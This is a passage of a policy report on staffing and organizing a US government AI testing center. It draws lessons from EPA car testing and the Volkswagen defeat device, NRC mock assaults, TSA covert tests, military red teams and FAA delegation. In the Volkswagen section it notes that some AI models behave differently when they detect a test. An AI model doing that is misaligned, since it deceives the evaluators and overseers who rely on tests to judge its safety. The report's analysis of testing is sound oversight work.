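| Hiring route | Who can serve | Who pays | Main restriction |
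|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers | The government, the home employer or both | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | People from any employer | The government, up to about $163,000 a year, unless the expert waives the pay | Can't do regular employees' work or fill staff shortages |
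| Schedule A (exceptions to competitive hiring) | Usually people from any employer | The government | Some versions allow only 30 to 130 days' work a year |

Even these routes commonly take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically adds several more months, and the highest clearances can take over a year. A government that started hiring only when a developer offered it a new model would therefore have nobody in place before the release.

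The researchers' most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. Its members would get security clearances in advance, train together regularly and keep their normal jobs until the government called them. A new Top Secret clearance costs the government more than $5,000, so clearing 100 people would cost at least $500,000, only slightly more than the cost of one post in the $84 million estimate.

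A cheaper first step is to sign standby contracts with companies and research groups. These take months to set up, but the government can then order work within weeks, or in one to two months at the slowest. That is fast enough for a long investigation but too slow for the one-week windows the center had to test two of Anthropic's models. For tests that short, the center would need contractors who are already cleared and on retainer.

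The report is about national emergencies, such as a stolen model or an AI attack on the power grid, and routine testing has different needs. Twenty reservists who each served ten days a year would provide 200 days of work, less than one full-time employee provides. But if all twenty came for the same ten days, they could nearly double the center's late-2025 staff during an important test. A reserve is useful when several models need testing at once, but it can't replace the permanent staff who build the tests and know how to run them.

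Conflicts of interest are a particular problem for red-teaming. Special rules let people who work for the government for up to 130 days a year keep their outside salaries, but they may not take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. An OpenAI engineer with shares in the company probably could not test its next model, and might not be allowed to test a competitor's. These rules for individuals generally don't apply to contractors, but the government must prevent a contracting company from gaining an unfair advantage.

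University researchers and staff at nonprofit testers such as METR are easier to bring in, because fewer of them own shares in AI companies and their employers can lend them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. But there are far fewer of them, and an employer can end the loan at any time. It might well do so during a crisis, when it needs its experts too.

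## Case histories: regulators with their own laboratories

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tested cars in its own laboratory since the early 1970s, and carmakers need its certificate to sell a new model in the United States. The program that includes the laboratory spent $111.6 million in 2025, more than seven times CAISSI's funding. Yet university researchers, not the agency, first noticed a problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars.

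The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates the safety of the same cars, also tests them but doesn't approve them before sale. Histories like these can show that a way of organizing tests is workable and how it failed, but not how often it fails, because nobody knows how many cheats were never caught.

### The legal power to test

The EPA opened in December 1970, the same month Congress greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act. It took over car testing from an older federal air pollution office and set up its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, close to the Detroit carmakers. By 1972 it had one standard driving test. That December it warned manufacturers that it would not certify cars with "defeat devices", which weaken the pollution controls in normal driving.

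The act tells the head of the EPA to test any new vehicle that a maker submits, or to have it tested in whatever way the agency's head thinks fit. A certificate lasts for a year at most, so makers have to come back every model year. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding and Motor Vehicle Emission Standards Reconsideration* describes checks at three points:

1. Before production, makers submit test data from prototypes.
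2. During production, the EPA can inspect vehicles straight from the assembly line and order tests on them. Makers often build prototypes by hand, so a good prototype doesn't guarantee a good production car.
3. After sale, makers and the EPA test vehicles that people have been driving. If a family of vehicles fails, the maker has to recall it.

### Staff and budget

The 2024 figures in this table are from EPA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2025), and the later figures are from EPA (2026). A work-year is one person working full time for a year.

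| Fiscal year | Money | Work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual) | $110.9 million | 308.5 |
| 2025 (actual) | $111.6 million | 324.8 |
| 2026 (staff estimated) | $109.8 million | 265.6 |
| 2027 (requested) | $104.0 million | 303.7 |

Besides testing cars, the program's staff write emission standards, run a trading system for renewable fuel credits and expect to review about 4,900 certification requests a year. The number who need to be in the laboratory is much smaller. In December 2020, when vehicle testing was at around 60 percent of capacity, about 60 people regularly went in to do work they couldn't do from home, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory Has Taken Steps to Mitigate* (2021).

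Older headcounts are hard to compare with these. EPA's *Ann Arbor, Michigan*, a page archived in 2008, reports about 175 people at the laboratory, while E&E News' *The lonely fight to save an EPA lab from Trump's climate cuts* reported 436 scientists and engineers in 2017. The counts probably differ mostly because they included different groups of people.

In 2025 the EPA's established testing program cost about $344,000 per work-year. That is close to the $350,000 per post that the Institute for Progress assumed in its estimate for CAISSI, before adding contracts and computing. However, the EPA's figure also covers the laboratory's utilities.

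The vehicle program's estimate for 2026 has 18 percent fewer work-years than 2025 but only about 2 percent less money. The EPA as a whole was also shrinking. In July 2025 it announced a cut of nearly 23 percent from January's staffing, to 12,448 people (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *EPA's research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off*, 2025). For 2027 the agency wants to restore 38 of the vehicle program's work-years, mainly to "regain and retain primacy for certification of vehicles".

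EPA also has less to certify since its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* repealed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. The proposal for the repeal kept the rules on other pollutants and the fuel economy tests, so manufacturers still need certificates.

The program's budget has varied less than the proposals for it. For 2026 the president requested $100.7 million, and the program received $9 million more than that. But yearly totals can hide interruptions. The laboratory has no test data for January 2019 because the agency's funding had lapsed.

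### Fees

Makers pay part of the cost. The law allows fees that recover "all reasonable costs" of certification and testing, including tests of cars already on the road, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 7552*. Bunker (2026), in *Adjustment of the Motor Vehicle and Engine Compliance Program Fees*, set the 2027 fee for an ordinary car or light truck certificate at $31,910. The EPA calculates it in two parts, one for certification and one for tests of cars in use, each with the same formula:

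fee = (operating costs + labor costs × rise in consumer prices since 2002) × 1.169 ÷ average number of certificates

The calculation for certification uses operating costs of $3.32 million, labor costs of $2.55 million, a 1.79-fold rise in prices, and the average of 537.5 certificates a year that the EPA issued over the last two model years. The result is $17,154 per certificate. The same method gives about $14,756 for tests of cars in use.

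The fee formula divides a total by the number of certificates, so if makers applied for half as many, the fee would double and the EPA would collect about the same amount. But if engineers needed twice as long to check a car, the fee wouldn't rise unless the EPA changed the cost figures in its regulations.

With 543 certificates a year, as in 2025, the fee would bring in about $17 million annually, or 16 percent of the program's 2026 budget. Makers of trucks, motorcycles and other engines also pay fees, however.

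The EPA won't start reviewing an application until it has received the fee, according to its *Fees Information for the Motor Vehicle and Engine Compliance Program (MVECP)*. The fees go into a special Treasury fund, and the EPA can spend them only if Congress appropriates the money, according to PolicyRisk's *Motor Vehicle Compliance Program Fees*. A regulator funded this way still depends on Congress, even though industry pays the fees.

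### Makers test every model and the EPA retests a sample

A maker applies for a certificate for a "test group", meaning vehicles that share an engine design and pollution controls. It must show that they pass five standard tests, which imitate city driving, highway driving, aggressive driving, hot days and cold days. The EPA then tests some vehicles itself, choosing some at random and others because they use new technology or have had problems before.

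In the laboratory, the car drives on rollers connected to an electric motor, which imitates the resistance of a road. The driver must follow a fixed pattern of speeds, which takes 1,874 seconds (about half an hour) in the main test. Bags collect the exhaust for analysis. The fixed pattern lets the EPA compare its result with the maker's, but it also makes the test easy to recognize.

In a 2020 filing, EPA put the share it retests at 10 to 15 percent of all the vehicle tests that makers perform. The agency also tests used cars, usually between one and seven years old, according to EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*. Makers must test privately owned cars too, at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles. The inspector general's figures for cars and light trucks show how much of the work they do:

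| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New vehicles retested by the EPA | 123 | 42 |
| Vehicles in use tested by the EPA | 93 | 34 |
| Vehicles in use tested by makers | 2,132 | 1,187 |

In 2019 carmakers tested about 23 in-use vehicles for every one the EPA tested. The agency had to build this arrangement. According to TransportPolicy's guide *US*, the EPA's early enforcement programs deterred carmakers from reporting false results and pushed them to test production cars extensively at their own cost. The EPA could then shift its own resources to checking whether pollution controls last.

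Testing fell sharply in 2020 because the pandemic closed the laboratory from March to September. Staff gave priority to the vehicles most likely to cause excess pollution, judging by sales and technology, and audited some manufacturers remotely. The EPA's transportation office told the agency's Office of Inspector General that the lost testing "certainly did increase the risk of noncompliance", but that it couldn't say by how much. The transportation office also called in-house testing a strong deterrent.

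The office's opinion draws on experience, but the office also has an interest in keeping its laboratory. The number of possible violations it was pursuing in 2020 stayed close to normal, but any harm from the closure would have shown up later, because a concern often takes a year or more to become a formal allegation.

### How Volkswagen passed

Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was going through the standard emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but switched off important parts of them on the road, where cars with 2.0-liter diesel engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test.

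The EPA's retests were almost useless against this. If the agency had picked 15 percent of models at random each year, the chance of picking a particular model at least once in seven model years would have been 1 − 0.85⁷, or about 68 percent. So one of the cheating cars could easily have been on the rollers in Ann Arbor, where it would have passed. More generally, if the agency retests a share *s* of models each year, and a retest exposes a cheat with probability *d*, the chance of catching it within *n* years is

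1 − (1 − *s* × *d*)ⁿ

Volkswagen's software made *d* practically zero for the standard tests. Hiring more people to run those tests would have raised *s*, but the result would still have been close to zero.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to be cleaner there than in Europe and was not looking for fraud. The university team fitted portable instruments to three cars, two of them Volkswagens. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both passed when tested on rollers at California's state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments were unlikely to be at fault.

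After the team published its results in May 2014, the EPA and the California Air Resources Board asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and began a recall that December. The board tested repaired cars in the spring of 2015 and found that they still polluted too much on the road. The two regulators then told Volkswagen they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation, and in September the company admitted what it had done. The EPA made its allegations public on 18 September 2015. In November it alleged that Volkswagen had used a similar device in its 3.0-liter diesels, which emitted up to nine times the limit.

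By January 2017, the federal case had led to the indictment of six Volkswagen executives and employees, and to $4.3 billion in penalties, about 39 times the yearly budget of the EPA's vehicle program.

### Why the EPA missed it

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) reports the agency's own explanation:

- Diesels were a very small part of the car market, so the agency didn't think they needed special attention.
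- Volkswagen didn't disclose the software, although makers have to declare any feature that changes how the pollution controls work.
- The EPA used only the standard tests to check new cars, and had no way to detect a device designed around them.

Outside experts told the auditors that there had been no clear warning sign, and that most people assumed the threat of heavy American penalties would deter a big company. However, roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the university study. The EPA used such data only occasionally.

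The EPA had brought cases over defeat devices in passenger cars and vans since 1973, including one in 1974 against Volkswagen, which had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. Later cases involved 470,000 General Motors cars and 60,000 Ford vans. These cases show that carmakers kept trying to cheat, but they include only those the EPA caught, so they can't show what share went undetected.

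A shortage of staff may have contributed. The number of people checking cars and light trucks had stayed the same since 2012 while applications and cars on the road increased, and a busier team has less time for a small group of diesels. But portable instruments were already available, and the university needed only three cars. The EPA's main problem was that it kept using tests that carmakers could predict. This judgment depends largely on the agency's own account, because the auditors didn't examine how well its controls had worked before 2015.

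### What the laboratory's own experts achieved

Once someone else had raised the alarm, having engineers in government made a big difference. A regulator without a laboratory would have had trouble challenging Volkswagen's technical excuses or checking whether the recall had worked. California's regulator did the decisive retests, so the EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor doesn't deserve all the credit. Technical skill would not have been enough without the power to withhold a certificate.

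The EPA also changed its methods quickly. In September 2015 it told carmakers that it might test any car under any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. Its new "special testing" varies the standard driving patterns, adds new ones and uses portable instruments to measure emissions on the road. Carmakers don't know in advance which tests to expect. In January 2017 the agency issued Fiat Chrysler a notice of violation after finding another undeclared device, this time in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 trucks.

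The EPA's own staff had found a problem before, when they checked something other than the exhaust. The laboratory sets up its rollers using a figure for the resistance a car meets on a real road, which the car's maker supplies. If the figure is too low, the engine has less work to do in the test, and the car appears to pollute less and use less fuel than it really does. After new rules in 2012, the EPA audited these figures and found violations that led to a $100 million penalty. It might have repeated the standard test for years without noticing them, because the test relied on the makers' figures.

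This kind of checking takes people who know the tests well enough to see how a company could get around them. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that the vehicle program could recruit competent engineers and scientists and that few of them left. But special testing put more pressure on the same number of staff, and in 2018 the agency still had no written procedures for it. The auditors worried that a future manager with a tight budget might drop the testing. The EPA agreed to write the procedures and by May 2021 had completed six of the audit's seven recommendations.

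### NHTSA: testing after cars go on sale

Under a 1966 law, carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. The agency buys some cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would, and has them tested, mostly by contractors. If a car fails, or if a dangerous defect appears later, the agency can investigate and order a recall. It also has its own research center in East Liberty, Ohio, where engineers develop test methods and examine suspected defects.

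Makers don't have to wait for NHTSA, so a shortage of testers doesn't delay new models. Because NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers, makers can't send it specially prepared ones, which is a risk when the EPA tests prototypes. Buying from dealers would not have stopped Volkswagen's cheating, because the software was also in the diesels that customers bought. The main disadvantage of NHTSA's approach is that people may already be driving a dangerous car when the agency discovers the fault. NHTSA then has to build a case for a recall, whereas the EPA can withhold a certificate until the maker explains the problem.

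Buying a sample of cars works for crash tests because every car of the same model should crumple in much the same way. Automated driving is harder to test because a system may handle millions of ordinary miles and then fail at an unusual junction, and a maker can change how it drives with a software update after NHTSA has bought its sample. No federal safety standard sets a test for how well such a system drives, so the agency relies heavily on crash reports from companies and on its own investigations. This work needs specialists in software and sensors, but the federal staff cuts of early 2025 included members of NHTSA's small automated driving team.

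## Case histories: officials who play the attacker

Volkswagen could write software to beat the EPA's driving test because it knew what the test would be. Attackers who choose their own methods are harder to prepare for. Three American programs use such attackers to test security, through mock assaults on nuclear plants, attempts to smuggle weapons through airport checkpoints, and hacking of military networks. All three have had trouble finding enough independent attackers or getting flaws fixed.

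Much of the record is secret, so the public documents reveal more about how the programs work than about how often the attackers win.

### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has run mock assaults, called force-on-force exercises, since 1982. Congress made them compulsory in 2005. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC must evaluate plants' private guards at least once every three years, include exercises in the evaluation, and deal with any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

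Each plant has to withstand a "design basis threat". This describes the number of attackers to expect and their training, weapons and tactics, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The details are secret. The definition gives the guards a fair standard, since no private force could stop an army, but the exercises leave out anything beyond it. Lyman (2026) points out in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that the NRC has never required defenses against attack by jets or drones. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter security.

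NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* and a background paper by NRC staff describe how the exercises worked in 2025:

1. Inspectors spent a week at the plant. They toured the site, studied the guards' plans and played out attacks on a model. With advice from serving special operations troops, they then wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weak points.
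2. Over the next two weeks the attackers rehearsed and the plant prepared its referees. The plant could also object to scenarios that it thought were unrealistic or went beyond the defined threat.
3. In the final week the attackers tried to reach a "target set", a group of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides used laser gear and blanks, while a second guard force protected the real plant.

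The plant failed if the attackers "destroyed" everything in the target set.

Plants know about these tests in advance. In 2006 the NRC was giving them ten weeks' notice, for safety and logistics. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, the head of a watchdog group complained that guards had ample time to prepare, and that some referees were volunteers from the plant with no security experience. An exercise therefore shows how well a plant can defend itself when it is ready, which is probably better than it could on an ordinary night.

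### Who supplies the attackers

Before 2001 the attackers were local police or guards from the tested plant or other plants. After the September 11 attacks the NRC ran trial exercises and found that these teams didn't always fight like a well-trained enemy. It considered building its own team, but hiring the 40 full-time people it needed, all with special operations or security training, could have taken a year. The Institute for Progress assumed $350,000 per post for CAISSI. At that rate, a team of 40 would cost $14 million a year to attack about 18 sites.

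The commissioners decided to let the industry supply a team that met NRC standards. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobbying group, gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. Wackenhut's attackers would often test the company's own guards, so they had a reason to go easy on their colleagues and to be tougher on plants guarded by competitors.

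After members of Congress and watchdog groups protested, NEI and Wackenhut promised that the attack team's manager would report directly to the chief executive, that the team would recruit from plants guarded by other firms, and that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program*, a 2006 report by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, called these steps reasonable but found that they couldn't guarantee separation between the attackers and the guards, and that the NRC had no power to enforce them. In March 2006 the manager who was supposed to keep the two groups apart moved to another operations job at Wackenhut.

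The investigators watched exercises at three plants and found no evidence of cheating and no sign that guards knew the scenarios in advance. About a third of the attackers came from other firms, and NRC inspectors approved the attack plans and judged the results. The arrangement seems to have worked well enough because the NRC controlled everything except who employed the attackers.

The investigators did criticize the NRC's staff for leaving a Department of Energy offer out of their options paper. The department had offered to provide attackers, probably through a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no nuclear power plants, and the investigators thought this could have met the deadline.

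Relying on the industry caused a different problem in 2018. Two power companies, Entergy and NextEra, left NEI and lost access to its attack team, so they formed their own from guards at their plants. The NRC had to pull staff from other work to supervise it, and billed the companies an extra $455,296 for the first year. In NRC's *Options for a Long-Term Alternative* (2019), the staff acknowledged that they had no contingency plan if the industry stopped supplying attackers. They compared three ways to find them:

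| Source of attackers | Time to set up | Risk of a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Teams run by the industry | None for existing teams, 2–6 months for a new one | Highest |
| A contractor hired by the NRC | 14–17 months | Depends on the contractor's other clients |
| The West Virginia National Guard | 10–13 months | Lowest |

The staff recommended industry teams, and the commissioners agreed in October 2019. One reason was that guards serve on a team for 18 to 24 months and then usually go back to their plants, where they can use what they learned about attacking. Some of the staff preferred the National Guard, which had no ties to the industry and looked like the cheapest option. Cost had little influence on the recommendation, partly because the companies wouldn't share much about what their teams cost.

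### Fewer failures and weaker tests

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the attackers had won at 27 of those tested, according to Lyman. The industry pressed the NRC to end the program, and the NRC did so that summer. It restored the program after staff who disagreed went to the press, but it was preparing to let plants test themselves when the September 11 attacks made that politically impossible.

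Results have improved since then. In 2025 the NRC planned 36 exercises, two at each of 18 sites. It canceled two because of bad weather and one because its funding had lapsed. In the other 33, the guards lost twice and had one marginal result. From 2018 to 2025 they lost eight exercises, never more than two in a year. Lyman agrees that security is much better than in the 1990s. But the attackers, the defined threat and the scoring have all changed, so the old and new failure rates aren't directly comparable. A single year is also a small sample, and two losses in 33 exercises are consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 1 to 20 percent.

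The NRC rated all eight losses "Green", its lowest level of significance. A plant with a Green rating has to correct the problem, but the NRC takes no further action. This is a mild rating for a test in which the attackers got everything they needed to damage the reactor. NRC staff say they discount the results because simulations and pauses for safety can distort a mock battle.

In 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop leading the exercises. That May, President Trump had ordered the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. In response, the NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed that the NRC keep leading exercises but let plants write the detailed scenarios, subject to the agency's approval. Losing an exercise would no longer count as a deficiency in itself. The staff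 thought the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios.

The commissioners approved those changes in April 2026 and also decided that the agency would stop leading exercises after the current cycle ends in 2028. It will instead watch an exercise that each plant runs for itself (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Lyman calls the industry's request "legally dubious" and notes that the staff hadn't offered the commissioners this option. By law, the commission "shall conduct" the evaluations, so the legal question is whether watching a plant's own exercise meets that requirement.

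NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says that the changes to security inspections as a whole keep the program's goals while using about half the resources. The saving in inspectors' time on the exercises is small in absolute terms. The old program allowed 393 inspection hours per plant, or about 7,100 hours a year for 18 plants, which is roughly four people's working time, not counting the attackers, travel and equipment. The staff's estimates imply that an NRC-led inspection with one exercise would take 112 to 176 hours under the new rules, saving the equivalent of two or three full-time inspectors nationwide.

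Plants will gain more control over their own tests, and a plant that designs its own attack can avoid the weaknesses it doesn't want exposed. The staff listed the risk to the program's perceived independence as one drawback of their own, milder proposal. They also wrote that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't see in a plant's written plans.

The NRC is also cutting back on cybersecurity inspections, from every two years to every three, although these produced 41 of the 61 security findings at nuclear plants in 2025. The staff argue that plants comply better after the first rounds of inspections, but acknowledge that with a longer gap, flaws could be found later. The agency depends on outside specialists for part of this work, and the commissioners have asked whether its own staff could take over by 2029.

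### Undercover tests at airports

The law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in 2001 requires it to test its screeners on the job. Since 2002 the agency's undercover inspectors have tried to carry mock bombs and other forbidden items through checkpoints, hide them in checked bags, and get into restricted areas such as runways. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, runs separate tests. Government employees play the attackers, so airports don't have to supply them.

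In June 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had gotten weapons or mock explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The department removed the TSA's acting head the same day. The inspector general found more problems with screeners' performance in 2017 but kept the detailed results classified.

Seventy tests were plenty to show that something was badly wrong. If they were typical of checkpoints in general, the true failure rate was almost certainly between 88 and 99 percent. It takes far more tests to show that a checkpoint works well. If a tester makes *n* attempts and the screeners stop them all, the highest failure rate that fits the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is roughly

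3/*n*

Even if the TSA had passed all 70 of the inspector general's tests, its failure rate could still have been about 4 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 tests. A small team can find a serious weakness quickly, but it can't run enough tests to show that a system is reliable. The TSA screens passengers at more than 400 airports, so 70 tests would have reached fewer than one airport in five, even with only one test at each.

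With so few tests, the choice of targets matters. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined the two TSA offices that then ran covert tests, Inspection and Security Operations. Inspection chose what to test using the agency's assessment of the most serious threats, while Security Operations relied mostly on its officials' professional judgment, according to HSToday. Experienced officials may guess well, but they can also keep testing familiar threats and miss new ones. The TSA has since decided to put Inspection in charge of all covert tests of checkpoints and checked bags, GAO reported.

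If inspectors choose targets by risk, the failure rate they find will be worse than the national average, so they can't use it to judge the whole system. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives is meant to cover the riskiest airports and also produce results that apply more widely. It would require the TSA to run at least three test scenarios based on the latest threats, include each of the highest-risk airports at least once a year, and document its methods so that the results are statistically valid. Testing at every major airport makes the results easier to generalize, though inspectors still learn little about any one airport from a single visit.

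### Red teams for military and civilian networks

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons and other military systems work in realistic conditions. Congress also directed it to test how well military commands can keep operating during a cyberattack, and the program began in fiscal year 2003, according to DOT&E. Most of the attackers belong to red teams run by the armed services. DOT&E pays for their time, plans the tests with them and analyzes the results.

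The number of tests is modest for an organization as large as the US military. DOT&E supported 54 events in fiscal 2018, according to that year's edition of its *Cybersecurity*, and 45 assessments in fiscal 2021, according to Breaking Defense (2022). These figures may not count exactly the same things, but they suggest that the program didn't grow much, although demand for it was rising.

The office has complained about a shortage of red teams for about a decade:

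- **Fiscal 2016:** Demand for red teams had more than doubled, according to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, and a new law requiring cyber assessments of major weapons was about to increase it further.
- **Fiscal 2018:** Red teams lost many of their most expert members to commercial jobs, as reported in C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon’s red team hackers need more time, personnel and money* (2019).
- **Fiscal 2021:** The teams were "stretched thin by high demand", in the words of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*.
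- **Fiscal 2022:** Private companies were still hiring away the staff, according to DefenseScoop's *Rapid loss of talent contributing to DOD cyber shortfalls*.
- **Fiscal 2025:** Demand was still increasing, and DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* called for more trained testers, with more expertise in AI and cloud systems.

DOT&E has an interest in a bigger budget, so its complaints aren't neutral evidence. But it is plausible that red teams lose hackers to industry, because many companies want their skills. AISI and CAISI have the same problem keeping AI specialists.

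The shortage affects the quality of the tests as well as their number. The office found that its teams couldn't routinely imitate sophisticated attacks by countries such as Russia and China. Such attackers may spend months inside a network before they do any damage, while a red team that has to move on to its next assignment can't wait that long. Some commands have tried longer tests. Federal News Network reported that US Pacific Command had a red team act as a persistent enemy in year-long exercises. This is more realistic, but one twelve-month test takes as much of a scarce team's time as twelve one-month assessments.

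In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He expected this to save more than $300 million a year. The order cut staff who plan the tests and interpret the results, so the services' red teams may be able to do less useful work even though it didn't directly reduce them. DOT&E later said it would study how recent cuts had affected expertise across the Pentagon's testing workforce.

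On the civilian side, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacks the networks of federal agencies and of infrastructure operators that ask for a test. In early 2025 it ended contracts that had supplied some of its red-team staff. One former contractor put the loss at more than 100 people. CISA denied it had laid off its red team and said it had been reviewing contracts to avoid duplication. The episode shows a weakness of relying on contractors, since a government can dismiss them much faster than it can train replacements.

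### Getting the flaws fixed

The TSA had trouble fixing flaws long before 2015. In 2008 it wasn't systematically recording why its undercover inspectors had succeeded, according to Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008). If a mock bomb gets through, the cause could be a tired screener, a poor machine or a bad procedure, and each needs a different remedy. An inspector who records only that the bomb got through therefore loses much of the test's value, despite having done most of the work.

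In 2015 the TSA set up a formal process for fixing weaknesses that affected the whole system. Its inspectors submitted nine, and by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them, Defense Daily reported, though some airports may have made their own improvements in the meantime. Running twice as many tests would mainly have added to the list of unresolved weaknesses. The process had no deadlines until GAO recommended them and the department added time frames for important steps, such as naming an official to take charge of each weakness, according to GAO. This cost little compared with hiring more inspectors, but the official in charge still needs staff and money to make the repair.

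DOT&E's teams do more of the follow-up themselves. They explain how they got in, offer specialists to help with repairs, and return to check that the same attack no longer works. DOT&E calls this "find-fix-verify". It has been so popular with commanders that demand for tests has grown, which puts more pressure on the teams.

Going back also takes time that a team could spend on new targets. Suppose a team can run *T* tests a year, a fraction *f* of first visits find a serious flaw, and each of those calls for one return visit. The number of new sites that it can test is

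*T*/(1 + *f*)

With 45 tests a year and flaws at 80 percent of sites, the team could visit only 25 new sites a year if it retested each flawed site once. It would look less productive than a team that visited 45 new sites and never went back, but it would know whether the repairs had worked.

The NRC has the most power to get repairs made, because it can order a plant to shut down. When an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant puts temporary protection in place while it works on a lasting fix. The company pays for the repair, and NRC inspectors later check a sample of the corrections. The TSA mostly tests its own staff and procedures, so its inspectors depend on other parts of the agency to fix the problems they find.

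Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well these systems work. The NRC withholds the details of its more serious findings, and GAO's 2019 report on the TSA is the public version of a classified one. Even the published totals can be misleading. The NRC made 48 percent fewer security findings in 2025 than in 2024, while the number of inspections fell by only 10 percent. Plants may have become more secure, as the agency suggests. But in June 2025 it also told inspectors to do only the minimum number of checks unless a plant was performing badly, which would usually lead to fewer findings.

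The public will soon know less about the exercises too, because the NRC will stop labeling them effective or ineffective. Its annual report to Congress will then no longer show how many the guards lost.

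## Case histories: regulators that supervise tests done by others

In the mock assaults on nuclear plants, power companies employed the attackers, but NRC inspectors wrote the scenarios and judged the results. Some regulators hand over more of the work through delegated testing, in which a company or a firm it hires runs the tests while the regulator sets the rules and supervises. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft. The Bank of England has banks hire hackers to attack their own systems. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reviews reports from private laboratories that test encryption products.

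These regulators get far more testing done than their own staff could do. They still need experts who can judge the work, and both the FAA and NIST have had too few.

### How the FAA delegates

Manufacturers can't sell a new airliner in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. The law lets the agency delegate much of the checking to qualified people outside government. *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell* traces this practice to the 1920s. The current program, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005. Under it, the FAA authorizes a company to set up a unit whose members act for the agency. These delegates decide whether designs and test results meet federal rules, but the company pays and supervises them.

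Delegates were meant to approve familiar, low-risk designs while FAA engineers concentrated on new or safety-critical ones, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In practice, delegates do most of the certification work. In 2018, delegates at four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own companies' aircraft.

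Before the 2005 program, each delegate dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under the new program, Boeing appointed and managed its own delegates, and its managers passed the delegates' questions on to the agency. FAA engineers had many fewer inquiries to handle, but they also heard less about what worried the delegates.

An international team that reviewed the 737 MAX's certification counted 45 FAA employees in the office overseeing Boeing, compared with about 1,500 Boeing delegates, a ratio of one to 33. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. If each engineer spent an entire 1,800-hour working year on oversight, each delegate would get about 29 hours of an engineer's time a year, or roughly half an hour a week. The real figure was lower because the engineers also did their own certification work.

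Taking back the work that the FAA delegates to companies would be expensive. In March 2019 Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told senators that it would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all of that work itself, according to AP's *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019). The estimate covers all the companies the FAA regulates, not just Boeing, and the $1.8 billion is about 120 times CAISI's yearly funding. Elwell was defending delegation, so he had a reason to choose a high number. But his figure comes to only $180,000 per employee. At the Institute for Progress's $350,000 per post, 10,000 people would cost $3.5 billion.

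### How the 737 MAX's software got past the FAA

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS took readings from only one of the two sensors on the sides of the plane, so if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

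The House committee's investigators reconstructed how this design reached passengers:

1. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing delegates knew about the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
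2. In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes of their meeting warned that calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to the plan.
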